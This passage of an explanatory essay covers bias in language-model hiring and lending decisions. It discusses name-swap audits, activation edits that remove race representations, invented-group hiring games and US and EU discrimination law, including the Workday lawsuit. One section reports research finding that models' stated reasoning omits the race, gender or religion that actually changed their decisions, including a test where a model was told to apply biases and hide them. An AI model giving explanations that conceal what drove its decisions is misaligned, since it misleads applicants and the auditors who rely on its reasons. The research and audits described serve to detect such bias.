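To see what happens when a model can't see a name, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the redacted Texas applications without adding new names. The ratings changed, but the adverse impact ratios changed relatively little. The groups still passed the lowest cutoff at nearly equal rates, with some evidence of disparities at the higher cutoffs.

In the swap experiment, changing names moved hiring rates by only a few percentage points, so removing names could not have altered the ratios much. The remaining differences came from the rest of the application or from chance, since the ratios are imprecise.

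The redacted text also still revealed the applicants' race and gender. The researchers ran each résumé and interview transcript through an OpenAI embedding model and trained a regression to predict race and gender from the resulting numbers. The regression did very well on applicants it hadn't seen, and about as well with the redacted text as with the original. It may have used clues such as dialect or a past job that mostly women do.

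Gaebler and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude in the 2024 version that language models can accurately infer these traits from blinded applications. A regression trained to find the traits could do so, but this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 inferred them or that they affected its ratings. GPT-3.5 may have responded only to differences between the groups in experience and interview answers.

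Other clues to race are a problem for the swap experiment as well. Weinberger points out that Bertrand and Mullainathan's study would have failed if employers could still have worked out an applicant's race from a neighborhood or college. In Texas, a White-sounding name could end up on an interview in which a Black applicant's speech was recognizable, which would tend to shrink the measured effect of race. The reduction was probably limited, because most of the models still named the intended race when asked.

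The researchers also imagine a hiring system that deletes every name before it scores an application. The system would pass a name-swap test, but they say passing would give only "limited assurances", because the system could still infer race from the rest of the text and penalize applicants for it.

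## Why the name matters: beliefs, missing information and changes inside the model

When a model scores an application lower under the name Lakisha than under the name Emily, the cause may resemble statistical discrimination (a guess about something the application leaves out) or taste-based discrimination (a fixed deduction for the name). An employer can correct a guess by adding the missing fact to the application, but that won't remove a fixed deduction. Economists' methods for telling the two apart only partly apply to models.

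### Adding information until the guessing stops

An employer who guesses should rely on guesses less as he learns more about the applicant. Suppose he believes that members of group $g$ score $\mu_g$ on average, and then sees $n$ test results that average $\bar{s}$. His estimate of the applicant combines the two:

$$\frac{\tau\mu_g + n\eta\,\bar{s}}{\tau + n\eta}$$

Here $\tau$ is the weight of his prior belief and $\eta$ the weight of each test. If the two weights are equal and he believes that White applicants average 70 and Black applicants 60, his estimates for Emily and Lakisha will differ even if both score 80 on every test. After one test he puts Emily at 75 and Lakisha at 70. After four he puts them at 78 and 76, and after nine at 79 and 78. If he also demands three extra points from Black applicants out of dislike, Lakisha's total disadvantage is 8 points after one test, 5 after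 four and 4 after nine. It approaches 3 as the number of tests grows, so the gap that remains when he has many test scores measures his dislike.

*Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that this method works only if the added information is of the same kind, such as more reviews of the same work. A degree is a different kind of evidence from a test score, and an employer may have separate beliefs about what a degree means for each group. Adding a degree can then shrink or widen the gap for reasons unrelated to dislike.

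A shrinking gap is ambiguous for other reasons too. When the outcome is a yes or a no, strong new evidence may put both applicants so far above the threshold that marking one of them down no longer changes the decision. The new fact may also settle the question, as the car's value did in the tests by Salinas and colleagues. A figure that nearly gives the answer would correct a mistaken belief, but it would also hide a taste for discrimination.

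### Beliefs that are false

The employer in the example may be wrong that Black applicants average 60. His gap would shrink in the same way if he were, so adding information can't distinguish a true generalization from a false one. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of discrimination published in ten economics journals from 1990 to 2018. Nearly half tested whether the discrimination came from taste or belief, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were accurate.

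Researchers often infer taste-based discrimination by elimination. If two groups perform equally well but employers treat them differently, the researchers conclude that employers dislike one group. But the data would look the same if employers falsely believed that one group performed worse.

An experiment by the same economists shows how this goes wrong. They paid some participants to answer questions and asked others, acting as employers, to name the most they would pay to hire each of 20 of these workers. The profiles gave country, gender and age but no test results. Employers offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the Americans had done slightly, but not significantly, better. When the researchers asked employers what they expected, the employers said they thought Americans would do much worse. Without that question, someone following the usual reasoning would have concluded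 that the employers disliked Americans. The researchers then told employers each group's real average, and the employers' next ten offers moved toward it. An employer who was using the belief as an excuse for dislike would have had little reason to change his offers.

### What taste and belief can mean for a model

A model never works alongside the applicant, so dislike in the ordinary sense is hard to apply to it. The distinction between beliefs and tastes can still be useful if we define them by what a researcher can measure. A belief is an estimate of something relevant to the job, such as reliability, that changes with the name and affects the decision. A taste is any effect of the name that remains when those estimates are equal. In a model, this effect could come from a tendency learned in post-training, such as scoring applicants from disadvantaged groups a little higher.

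Researchers can ask a model for its estimates, as they ask employers, but its answers may differ from the estimates that drive its decisions. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 about African Americans, it described them favorably, but it still judged speakers of African American English harshly.

Alternatively, researchers can look inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed combination of these numbers that is higher when the concept is present. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports such a direction for expertise. Shifting the activations in that direction changed the models' hiring decisions. The internal signals that affect hiring differed between demographic groups, but the hiring rates did not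 differ significantly. A model can therefore have something like a belief about a group without a gap in its decisions, perhaps because another influence offsets the belief's effect.

### Résumés with and without a work history

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports the largest test of missing information. In it, 29 models chose between pairs of invented résumés for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status. Some left out the applicant's work history, and with it their skills, which appeared only in the descriptions of past jobs. The table converts the paper's estimates for the 20 post-trained models into changes in the odds that a model picks the applicant.

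| Applicant | With a work history | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +15% | +10% |
| Black rather than White | +10% | +8% |
| Disabled rather than not disabled | −7% | −11% |

Adding a work history shrank the penalty for disability but widened the advantage for women. The change for Black applicants was too small to distinguish from chance. Both clear results could arise if the models make more negative assumptions about women and disabled applicants when evidence is missing, but also give women a separate bonus that outweighs this. Wang and colleagues compare the pattern to statistical discrimination in people and leave open whether the assumptions are accurate.

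However, a résumé with no work history implies that the applicant has never held a job, so the test adds negative information instead of only withholding information. In a cleaner version, the prompt would state that the employment record had not arrived yet.

Better skills also raised the models' log odds more for some groups than for others. An improvement of one standard deviation added 0.19 for a White man without a disability and 0.31 for a Black man without one. Neumark's correction for unequal variance assumes that skills have the same effect for every group, so it would give misleading results for these models.

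Ten of the comparisons paired a post-trained model with the version from before post-training. The advantages for women and Black applicants were about five times as large after post-training. This is the most direct evidence yet for Gaebler and colleagues' suggestion that post-training explains why models favor these groups. But the same training also made the models three to five times as responsive to qualifications. Before post-training, their answers barely distinguished good résumés from weak ones, so the advantages may have grown partly because the answers became less random.

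Racial gaps in scores can remain even when an application is detailed. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, gave 18 models loan applications that listed income, debts, savings, credit score and payment history. The models scored Black applicants 0.9 points higher than White ones out of 100. In hiring, where an application leaves more to guess, the gap was 1.1 points. If guessing about missing information caused these gaps, one would expect a bigger difference between the loan and hiring results. But Chupilkin never varied the amount of information, and he stated each applicant's race instead of using names.

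### Hiring from groups that don't exist

Beliefs about real groups come from too many sources to trace. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore used invented groups that were new to the models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago that appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026. The model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents are Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees one vacancy and one applicant from each group, hires one of them, and learns whether the hire succeeded. Every hire has a 90 percent chance of success, whatever the group or the job.

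The researchers sorted the jobs into four types, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both. If $p_k$ is the share of a group's hires that went to job type $k$, its stratification is

$$2 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

This measure is 0 for a group spread evenly over the four types and 2 for a group confined to one type. Random hiring gives an average of 0.25, because chance leaves some unevenness over 40 rounds. People who had played the same game averaged 0.84. The leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models stratified more than their predecessors.

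A consultant who knows nothing about the success rates might start by expecting 50 percent for every group. If a Tufa doctor then succeeds, the consultant's estimate for Tufa doctors rises to two thirds (by Bayes' rule, if every success rate was equally likely at the start). The estimates for the other groups stay at 50 percent, so the consultant chooses a Tufa for the next doctor vacancy too, and never discovers that an Aima would have done just as well. Economists call this statistical discrimination from an inaccurate belief.

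The stratification might also reflect no belief at all. Since 90 percent of hires succeed, a consultant who thought all four groups equal could repeat a choice out of convenience and lose nothing by it. People who had played the game rated some groups as more competent or trustworthy than others, but the measures for models describe only who got which job. When the researchers lowered the success rate to 10 percent, stratification fell. A bonus for hiring a variety of people brought stratification in nearly all the models below the level expected from random hiring, while asking them to be fair reduced it much less.

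Invented groups have none of the associations that a name carries, including class, age, fame and whatever post-training has taught a model about race. The results support this for most models, because the group that got the best jobs varied from run to run. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered without reasoning first, so something other than feedback may have influenced it, such as the fixed order in which the prompt listed the groups.

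The design also leaves out most of what matters in a real application, since the applicants have no résumés and the groups have no history. The result can't explain why a model treats Lakisha and Emily differently the first time it sees their names. It does reveal a risk that name-swap tests miss because they start a new session for each application. A hiring agent that keeps a record of past hires could pass such a test on its first day and develop a gap between groups later.

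A second version of the game, about placing refugees in Canadian cities, tested whether more information reduces stratification. Adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average. Adding hair color and tattoo shape, which had no obvious bearing on the decision, lowered it by 0.42, more than half as much. Anyone who adds facts to a dossier and sees a gap shrink should check how much the same amount of irrelevant text would shrink it.

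### Changing race inside the model

Researchers can also change how the model represents the applicant without changing the text. Karvonen and Marks did this with four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families, using the same method for race and gender. They had earlier found that adding realistic company details to hiring prompts brings out gaps between groups.

1. Run the model on many prompts that signal a Black person and many that signal a White person, and average the activations for each set.
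2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction $u$ that separates the two sets.
3. Measure how far each average lies along $u$, and take the midpoint, $b$.
4. While the model reads a new résumé, move every activation $v$ to that midpoint along $u$, and leave the rest of it alone:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

5. Compare interview rates for Black and White names with and without the edit.

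If the Black prompts average 6 along the direction and the White prompts average 2, the edit sets every activation to 4 along that direction, whichever name is on the résumé. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B selected Black candidates for interviews 11 percentage points more often than White candidates when the prompt included a description of Meta's culture. After the edit, gaps were typically under 1 point in all four models and never above 2.5 points.

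The same edit also worked on a cue it wasn't built from. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college alumni network to anonymous résumés, using either historically Black colleges such as Morehouse or mostly White ones such as Emory. The models favored the candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed that gap. This suggests the models were responding to inferred race and not only to the colleges' prestige.

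Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, used a different method to look for representations of race in two small models. They searched for a set of directions in the model's activations along which copying one applicant's values to another would change the decision just as swapping their names would. In Google's Gemma 2B, they needed 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. Copying those reproduced the effect of a name swap in up to 85 percent of cases in a college admissions task.

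The researchers then replaced this part of each applicant's activations with the average over all races. Before the change, Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with White names and 50 percent of those with Black names. Afterward, it admitted 58 percent and 63 percent, respectively. The overall measure of racial difference fell by more than half, but the gap between these two groups now favored Black applicants.

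### What the edit has to leave alone

These experiments come closer than a name swap to measuring the effect of inferred race, but only if the direction encodes race alone. Both pairs of researchers found the direction by comparing prompts for different races, so it also encodes whatever else differed between the prompts. If the Black names also suggested a working-class background, moving activations to the midpoint erases some of that too. A researcher could detect this by giving the edited model the placebo test that Dafoe and colleagues recommend. If the model's guesses about age or parents' education also become more alike across names, the edit has removed more than race.

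Nguyen and Tan's results also raise doubts about whether a model has a single representation of race. Editing the directions they found in admissions prompts reduced the differences in a hiring task too. But when they rewrote the admissions profile as a bulleted list, the same edit cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41 percent to 4 percent. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the edit worked hardly better than replacing the whole layer with its average. Karvonen and Marks's edit worked better on new prompts, possibly because their models were about ten times as large.

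The edit must also not damage the model in other ways. A model that rejects every applicant has no racial gap. Nguyen and Tan's model did this in the hiring task when they deleted the race directions instead of averaging them, and also when they deleted 500 random dimensions. Karvonen and Marks checked for damage with a general knowledge test, on which scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. A more relevant check for hiring would be to test whether the edited model still prefers strong applicants to weak ones.

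Even a perfect edit would not separate taste from belief, because hiding the applicant's race from the rest of the computation would remove both a fixed bonus for one race and a mistaken guess about ability based on race. To separate them, a researcher would have to change the applicant's race while holding the model's estimate of their ability fixed, for example with a direction like the one for expertise.

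### Reasons that never appear

An employer could miss bias by relying on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though reading it would be simpler than running tests. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing in that reasoning. They had a language model propose factors from a few sample applications and write versions of the applications with and without each factor. They counted a factor if it shifted decisions significantly and was cited in the reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

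They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five models favored women and five favored Black applicants, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points, and their responses usually didn't mention this. The search also found factors that few auditors would think to test. Some models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, and one favored job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it.

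Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the debt. Each explanation looks reasonable on its own. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12 percent of the responses where the decision changed. Similarly, Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which an applicant's race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and found that the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

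The method is imperfect. Rewriting the applications sometimes changed more than the intended factor. A filter for this removed 42 percent of the candidates, but it can't have caught every case. The program that judged whether a model had cited a factor agreed with human readers 84 percent of the time. To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed one model to apply biases and hide them, and the method found 34 of the 40 biases.

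A model's responses are no easier to interpret when they do mention race. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent of GPT-4.1's. Grok's loan decisions described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". That may be true, but the explanation is also model output, and testing it requires comparing decisions made with and without the detail.

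## From a measured gap to disparate treatment in law

Judges are used to decision makers who leave the real reason out of their explanations, so a hiring model that never mentions race in its explanations is a familiar problem. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination, forbids employers from refusing to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An applicant who claims disparate treatment has to show that the trait helped cause the decision and that the employer intended to treat her differently. A name-swap test can be strong evidence of cause but is much weaker evidence of intent.

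Few applicants have direct proof of either. In the *Mobley v. Workday order* (2024), a ruling in a lawsuit over hiring software, Judge Rita Lin describes the usual indirect proof. The applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified and was turned down. She also shows that similar people outside the group fared better, or that something else about the rejection suggests discrimination. Swapping the name on an application creates a comparison candidate whose application is otherwise identical.

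### But-for cause and motivating factor

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that the ordinary test of "because of" is to change "one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If it does, that thing is a but-for cause, and a decision can have several. Federal age claims require but-for causation, as do race claims under Section 1981, a Reconstruction-era statute on contracts. Since 1991, Title VII has also accepted a weaker showing, that the trait was one motivating factor among others.

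The difference matters for software that gives scores. Let $q$ be the score a dossier would get under a White-sounding name, $d$ the deduction for a Black-sounding one, and $c$ the bar. The deduction is a but-for cause of rejection only when

$$q \ge c > q - d$$

If an employer requires a score of 70 for an interview and deducts 2 points because of race, an applicant who would otherwise score 71 loses her interview because of the deduction, while one who would otherwise score 60 would have been rejected anyway. The second applicant may still have a motivating-factor claim, since race affected her score. But if the employer proves that it would have rejected her regardless, the court can't award her damages or the job, though it can order the employer to stop the practice and pay her legal fees.

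### Generalizations that are true

Title VII forbids statistical discrimination even when the guess about the group is accurate. The leading case is *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average and so collect more. The statistic was right, and nobody claimed that the department disliked women. The department still lost, because the statute protects individuals and many women die young. A screener that marks women down because women leave a job sooner on average would be in the same position, even if its data were good.

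The rule covers guesses based on the protected trait. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), an employer fired a man shortly before his pension rights vested. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service is not the same as acting on age, even though the two are correlated. Judge Lin also cites this case. A company whose model scores applicants named Lakisha lower could cite it to argue that the model reacted to a rare word or a supposed working-class background, and that Title VII protects neither.

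Information equivalence therefore has a legal counterpart. *Manhart* applies if the model classifies Lakisha as Black and, on that basis, as poor. If it infers poverty directly from her name, the company has a better argument but could still lose. In *El-Hakem v. BJY* (2005), where a chief executive insisted on calling an Arab employee "Manny", a federal appeals court accepted that names are often a proxy for race and ethnicity.

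### Testers as plaintiffs and as evidence

Courts have accepted live testers for decades, most readily in housing. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available but told a White tester that it did. The Supreme Court let the Black tester sue even though she never meant to rent, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about housing.

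Employment testers have had mixed results in court. In 1994 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected testers' own claims against an employment agency but let the organization that sent them continue with its claims. In 2000 the appeals court in Chicago allowed two Black testers to sue an employer under Title VII, but not under Section 1981, because they did not want to make a contract.

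A fictitious applicant can't sue, so a name-swap test can enter a case only as evidence for someone else, usually through an expert whose method the judge has to find reliable. Judges consider, among other things, whether the method has a known error rate, so an expert who measured the noise floor is in a better position than one who ran each prompt once. A model is also easier to retest than a personnel office, because the company can rerun the version that rejected the plaintiff if it kept a copy, while a recruiter who answered the test résumés may have left.

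### What an average gap proves about one applicant

If changing only the name reproducibly changes a model's answer, the experiment is close to a literal performance of the *Bostock* test. The defense can reply that the test changed a name and not a race, that the expert's prompt or cutoff differed from the employer's, or that a recruiter may have read the file and rejected the applicant for other reasons. An expert can meet the second objection by using the employer's own prompt and cutoff, but answering the others requires evidence from outside the test.

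It is difficult for an expert to draw a conclusion about one applicant from an average gap alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the older model in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, rejected about 10 percent of the profiles with Black-sounding names and 8 percent of those with White-sounding names. Of the roughly 2,400 profiles it rejected under Black-sounding names, 953 passed under White-sounding names. So if we pick one of those rejected applicants at random, there is about a 40 percent chance that the same profile would have passed under the White-sounding name. That figure alone falls short of the civil standard, which requires a plaintiff to show that her account is more likely than not.

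Even 40 percent is generous, because 443 pairs went the other way. If those show how often the answer changes for reasons unrelated to a penalty on Black-sounding names, the penalty explains only the excess of 510. With $r_B$ and $r_W$ for the two rejection rates, its share of the rejections is

$$\frac{r_B - r_W}{r_B} = \frac{10.1 - 7.9}{10.1} \approx 0.2$$

Some judges use the same arithmetic in lawsuits over toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease. If it didn't, exposure probably didn't cause the average exposed patient's illness. Here the name raised the risk of rejection by only about a quarter.

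With software, though, nobody has to argue from the average. An expert with access can rerun the plaintiff's own application many times under each kind of name. If it passes with probability $p_W$ under White-sounding names and $p_B$ under Black-sounding ones, the chance that the other kind of name would have saved a rejected application is at least

$$\frac{p_W - p_B}{1 - p_B}$$

For pass rates of 90 and 30 percent, this is 86 percent, which should satisfy a court on but-for cause if the name affected the result by signaling race. For pass rates of 60 and 58 percent, it is 5 percent, and the rerun does very little to establish but-for cause.

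Small average gaps are more useful in a claim on behalf of a group. Under *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), plaintiffs can use statistics to show that discrimination was an employer's standard practice. Each rejected member of the group is then presumed to have been discriminated against, unless the employer shows that it had a lawful reason for rejecting her. A deduction that software applies to everyone in the group looks like a clear case of a standard practice. The defense would answer that even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with 24,024 pairs, and that two points is too little to call a practice. Title VII sets no minimum amount of unequal treatment, so the size of the gap seems more relevant to how many people can recover than to whether the employer broke the law.

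### Whose intent

Intent in this area of law doesn't require hostility. An employer that openly treats women differently intends the difference, even if its aim is to protect them or to balance a pension fund. But someone must have adopted the rule, and nobody gives a language model a rule that lowers scores for the name Lakisha.

At a hearing in the Workday case, Judge Lin raised the related problem of a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them about the filter. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that if the vendor were not liable as the employer's agent, apparently nobody would be. She held that a vendor can be an agent when employers hand it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates, whether software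 or a person does that job.

Her answer works when the vendor knows about the penalty. Courts have not settled what happens when the penalty emerged from training and neither company knows about it. Plaintiffs can argue from *Manhart* that a system whose output depends on the name applies a racial rule, and that the employer adopted the rule by using the system. The companies can reply that the Los Angeles department knew it charged women more.

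Judge Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday partly because, under the precedents she followed, knowing that a policy harms a group doesn't amount to intending the harm. Those precedents concern neutral policies with unequal effects. If a name-swap test shows that a tool's answer changes when only the name does, the tool is harder to call neutral, and a vendor that sees the result and keeps selling the same version has arguably chosen the different treatment. That seems the better argument, but it also gives companies a reason not to test, or to have their lawyers run the tests.

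*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, describes an order of May 29, 2026, that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data. Workday's attorneys had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. The company did not lose the privilege by telling customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias.

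### Gaps in favor of minorities

Since 2024, most models that show a racial gap in tests like *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* have favored Black-sounding names. A White applicant claiming disparate treatment would have to prove the same things as a Black applicant. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Title VII protects White workers too, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) it unanimously rejected a rule that had required extra evidence from plaintiffs in majority groups.

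An employer might defend the bonus as affirmative action. The Court has allowed some voluntary plans to correct a marked imbalance in a job category, provided they don't shut out other workers. But an employer has to adopt such a plan deliberately, so a preference that a developer's post-training happened to produce doesn't qualify. Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. It is an open question whether a model's rating of a résumé counts as such a test.

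Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that the two gaps can differ morally, because a record can mean different things for applicants of different races. Current doctrine leaves an employer little room to make that argument.

### Auditing the outcome instead

A disparate-impact claim does not require proof of intent. The plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused a less harmful alternative. The usual first measure of disparity is the adverse impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Under guidelines adopted in 1978, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically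 and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants seek a job, and every applicant's name reveals their race. Based on their applications without names, 60 of the White applicants and 40 of the Black applicants score above the cutoff, and 20 in each group score just below it. One system ignores names, while another adds enough points for a Black-sounding name to give the 20 Black applicants just below the cutoff a passing score.

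| System | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Adverse impact ratio | Decisions that change with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores names | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0 of 200 |
| Adds points for Black-sounding names | 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 40 of 200 |

The system that ignores names passes the name-swap test but fails the four-fifths rule. The other system selects both groups at the same rate, but 20 Black applicants would lose their places if they had White-sounding names, and 20 White applicants would gain places if they had Black-sounding names. Those 20 White applicants could bring a disparate-treatment claim.

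An employer can't simply fix the first system by turning it into the second. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court ruled for the candidates who had done well. It held that before an employer acts on race to avoid a disparate-impact case, it needs strong evidence that it would lose that case. Lowering the bar for everyone is lawful, but in this example it would advance 80 White and 60 Black applicants, and the ratio of 0.75 is still too low. The employer would do better to ask whether the bar measures something the job requires.

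An outcome audit would also have cleared GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose gap in favor of White-sounding names gives a ratio of about 0.98.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, relies on outcome audits. An employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compute impact ratios by race and sex, and must publish them. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5 percent could therefore publish ratios that show little disparity at the median, even if there is a large disparity among the applicants it interviews.

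Gaebler and colleagues point out that the law requires nothing further when an audit finds a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. They cite a count of only nineteen audits published in the first six months. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. But in December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one.

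### The Workday case

The lawsuit most likely to test these rules on hiring software is about outcomes. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that use its software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Judge Lin found in July 2024 that this record, together with allegations about biased training data, made disparate impact plausible enough for the case to continue. She also accepted that software could infer his race from a degree at a historically Black college and his age from his graduation year, cues that would stay the same in a test that swapped only his name.

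The ruling of June 22, 2026, mainly concerned whether California law applied. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* describes it more broadly, as requiring Workday to face class-action claims by Black applicants, women and older workers, but no judge had certified a class for the race and sex claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly runs its screening tools from its headquarters there, wherever the applicants live. She also allowed a disability claim about proxies such as medical leave, but dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Workday denies the allegations and told Reuters that its technology considers only job qualifications, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California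 Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July a judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows applicants to bring disparate-impact claims over age.

The plaintiffs asked for class certification on September 14, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. Workday filed its opposition on November 10, and also asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim after she provisionally approved it in May 2025. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes the filings. Workday contends that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation. It adds that applicants reported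 the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so a feature could change who gets through without changing what these applicants reported. Rerunning the applications with the cues changed would be more informative. But the plaintiffs did not get the customers' applicant data from Workday in May, because the magistrate judge found they hadn't shown it was Workday's to hand over. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

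### Enforcement and new duties

The federal government has largely withdrawn from cases like Mobley's. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had filed a brief supporting Mobley a year earlier, but after the order it told its staff to close, by the end of September 2025, pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Private plaintiffs can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Disparate treatment remains a federal priority, including treatment that disadvantages White or male applicants. The commission may therefore be more interested in a name-swap result than in a poor adverse impact ratio.

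Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected trait. A Texas law that took effect the same day bans AI systems built or used with intent to discriminate. Under that law, disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. Under California rules from October 2025, an employer's anti-bias testing, or its failure to test, can count in a discrimination case. Mills reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

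The European Union regulates AI hiring systems as well as hiring decisions. Its AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and assess its conformity with the act before selling it. Employers who use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is involved. The act does not require a name-swap test or set a minimum ratio between groups. Under the version adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.
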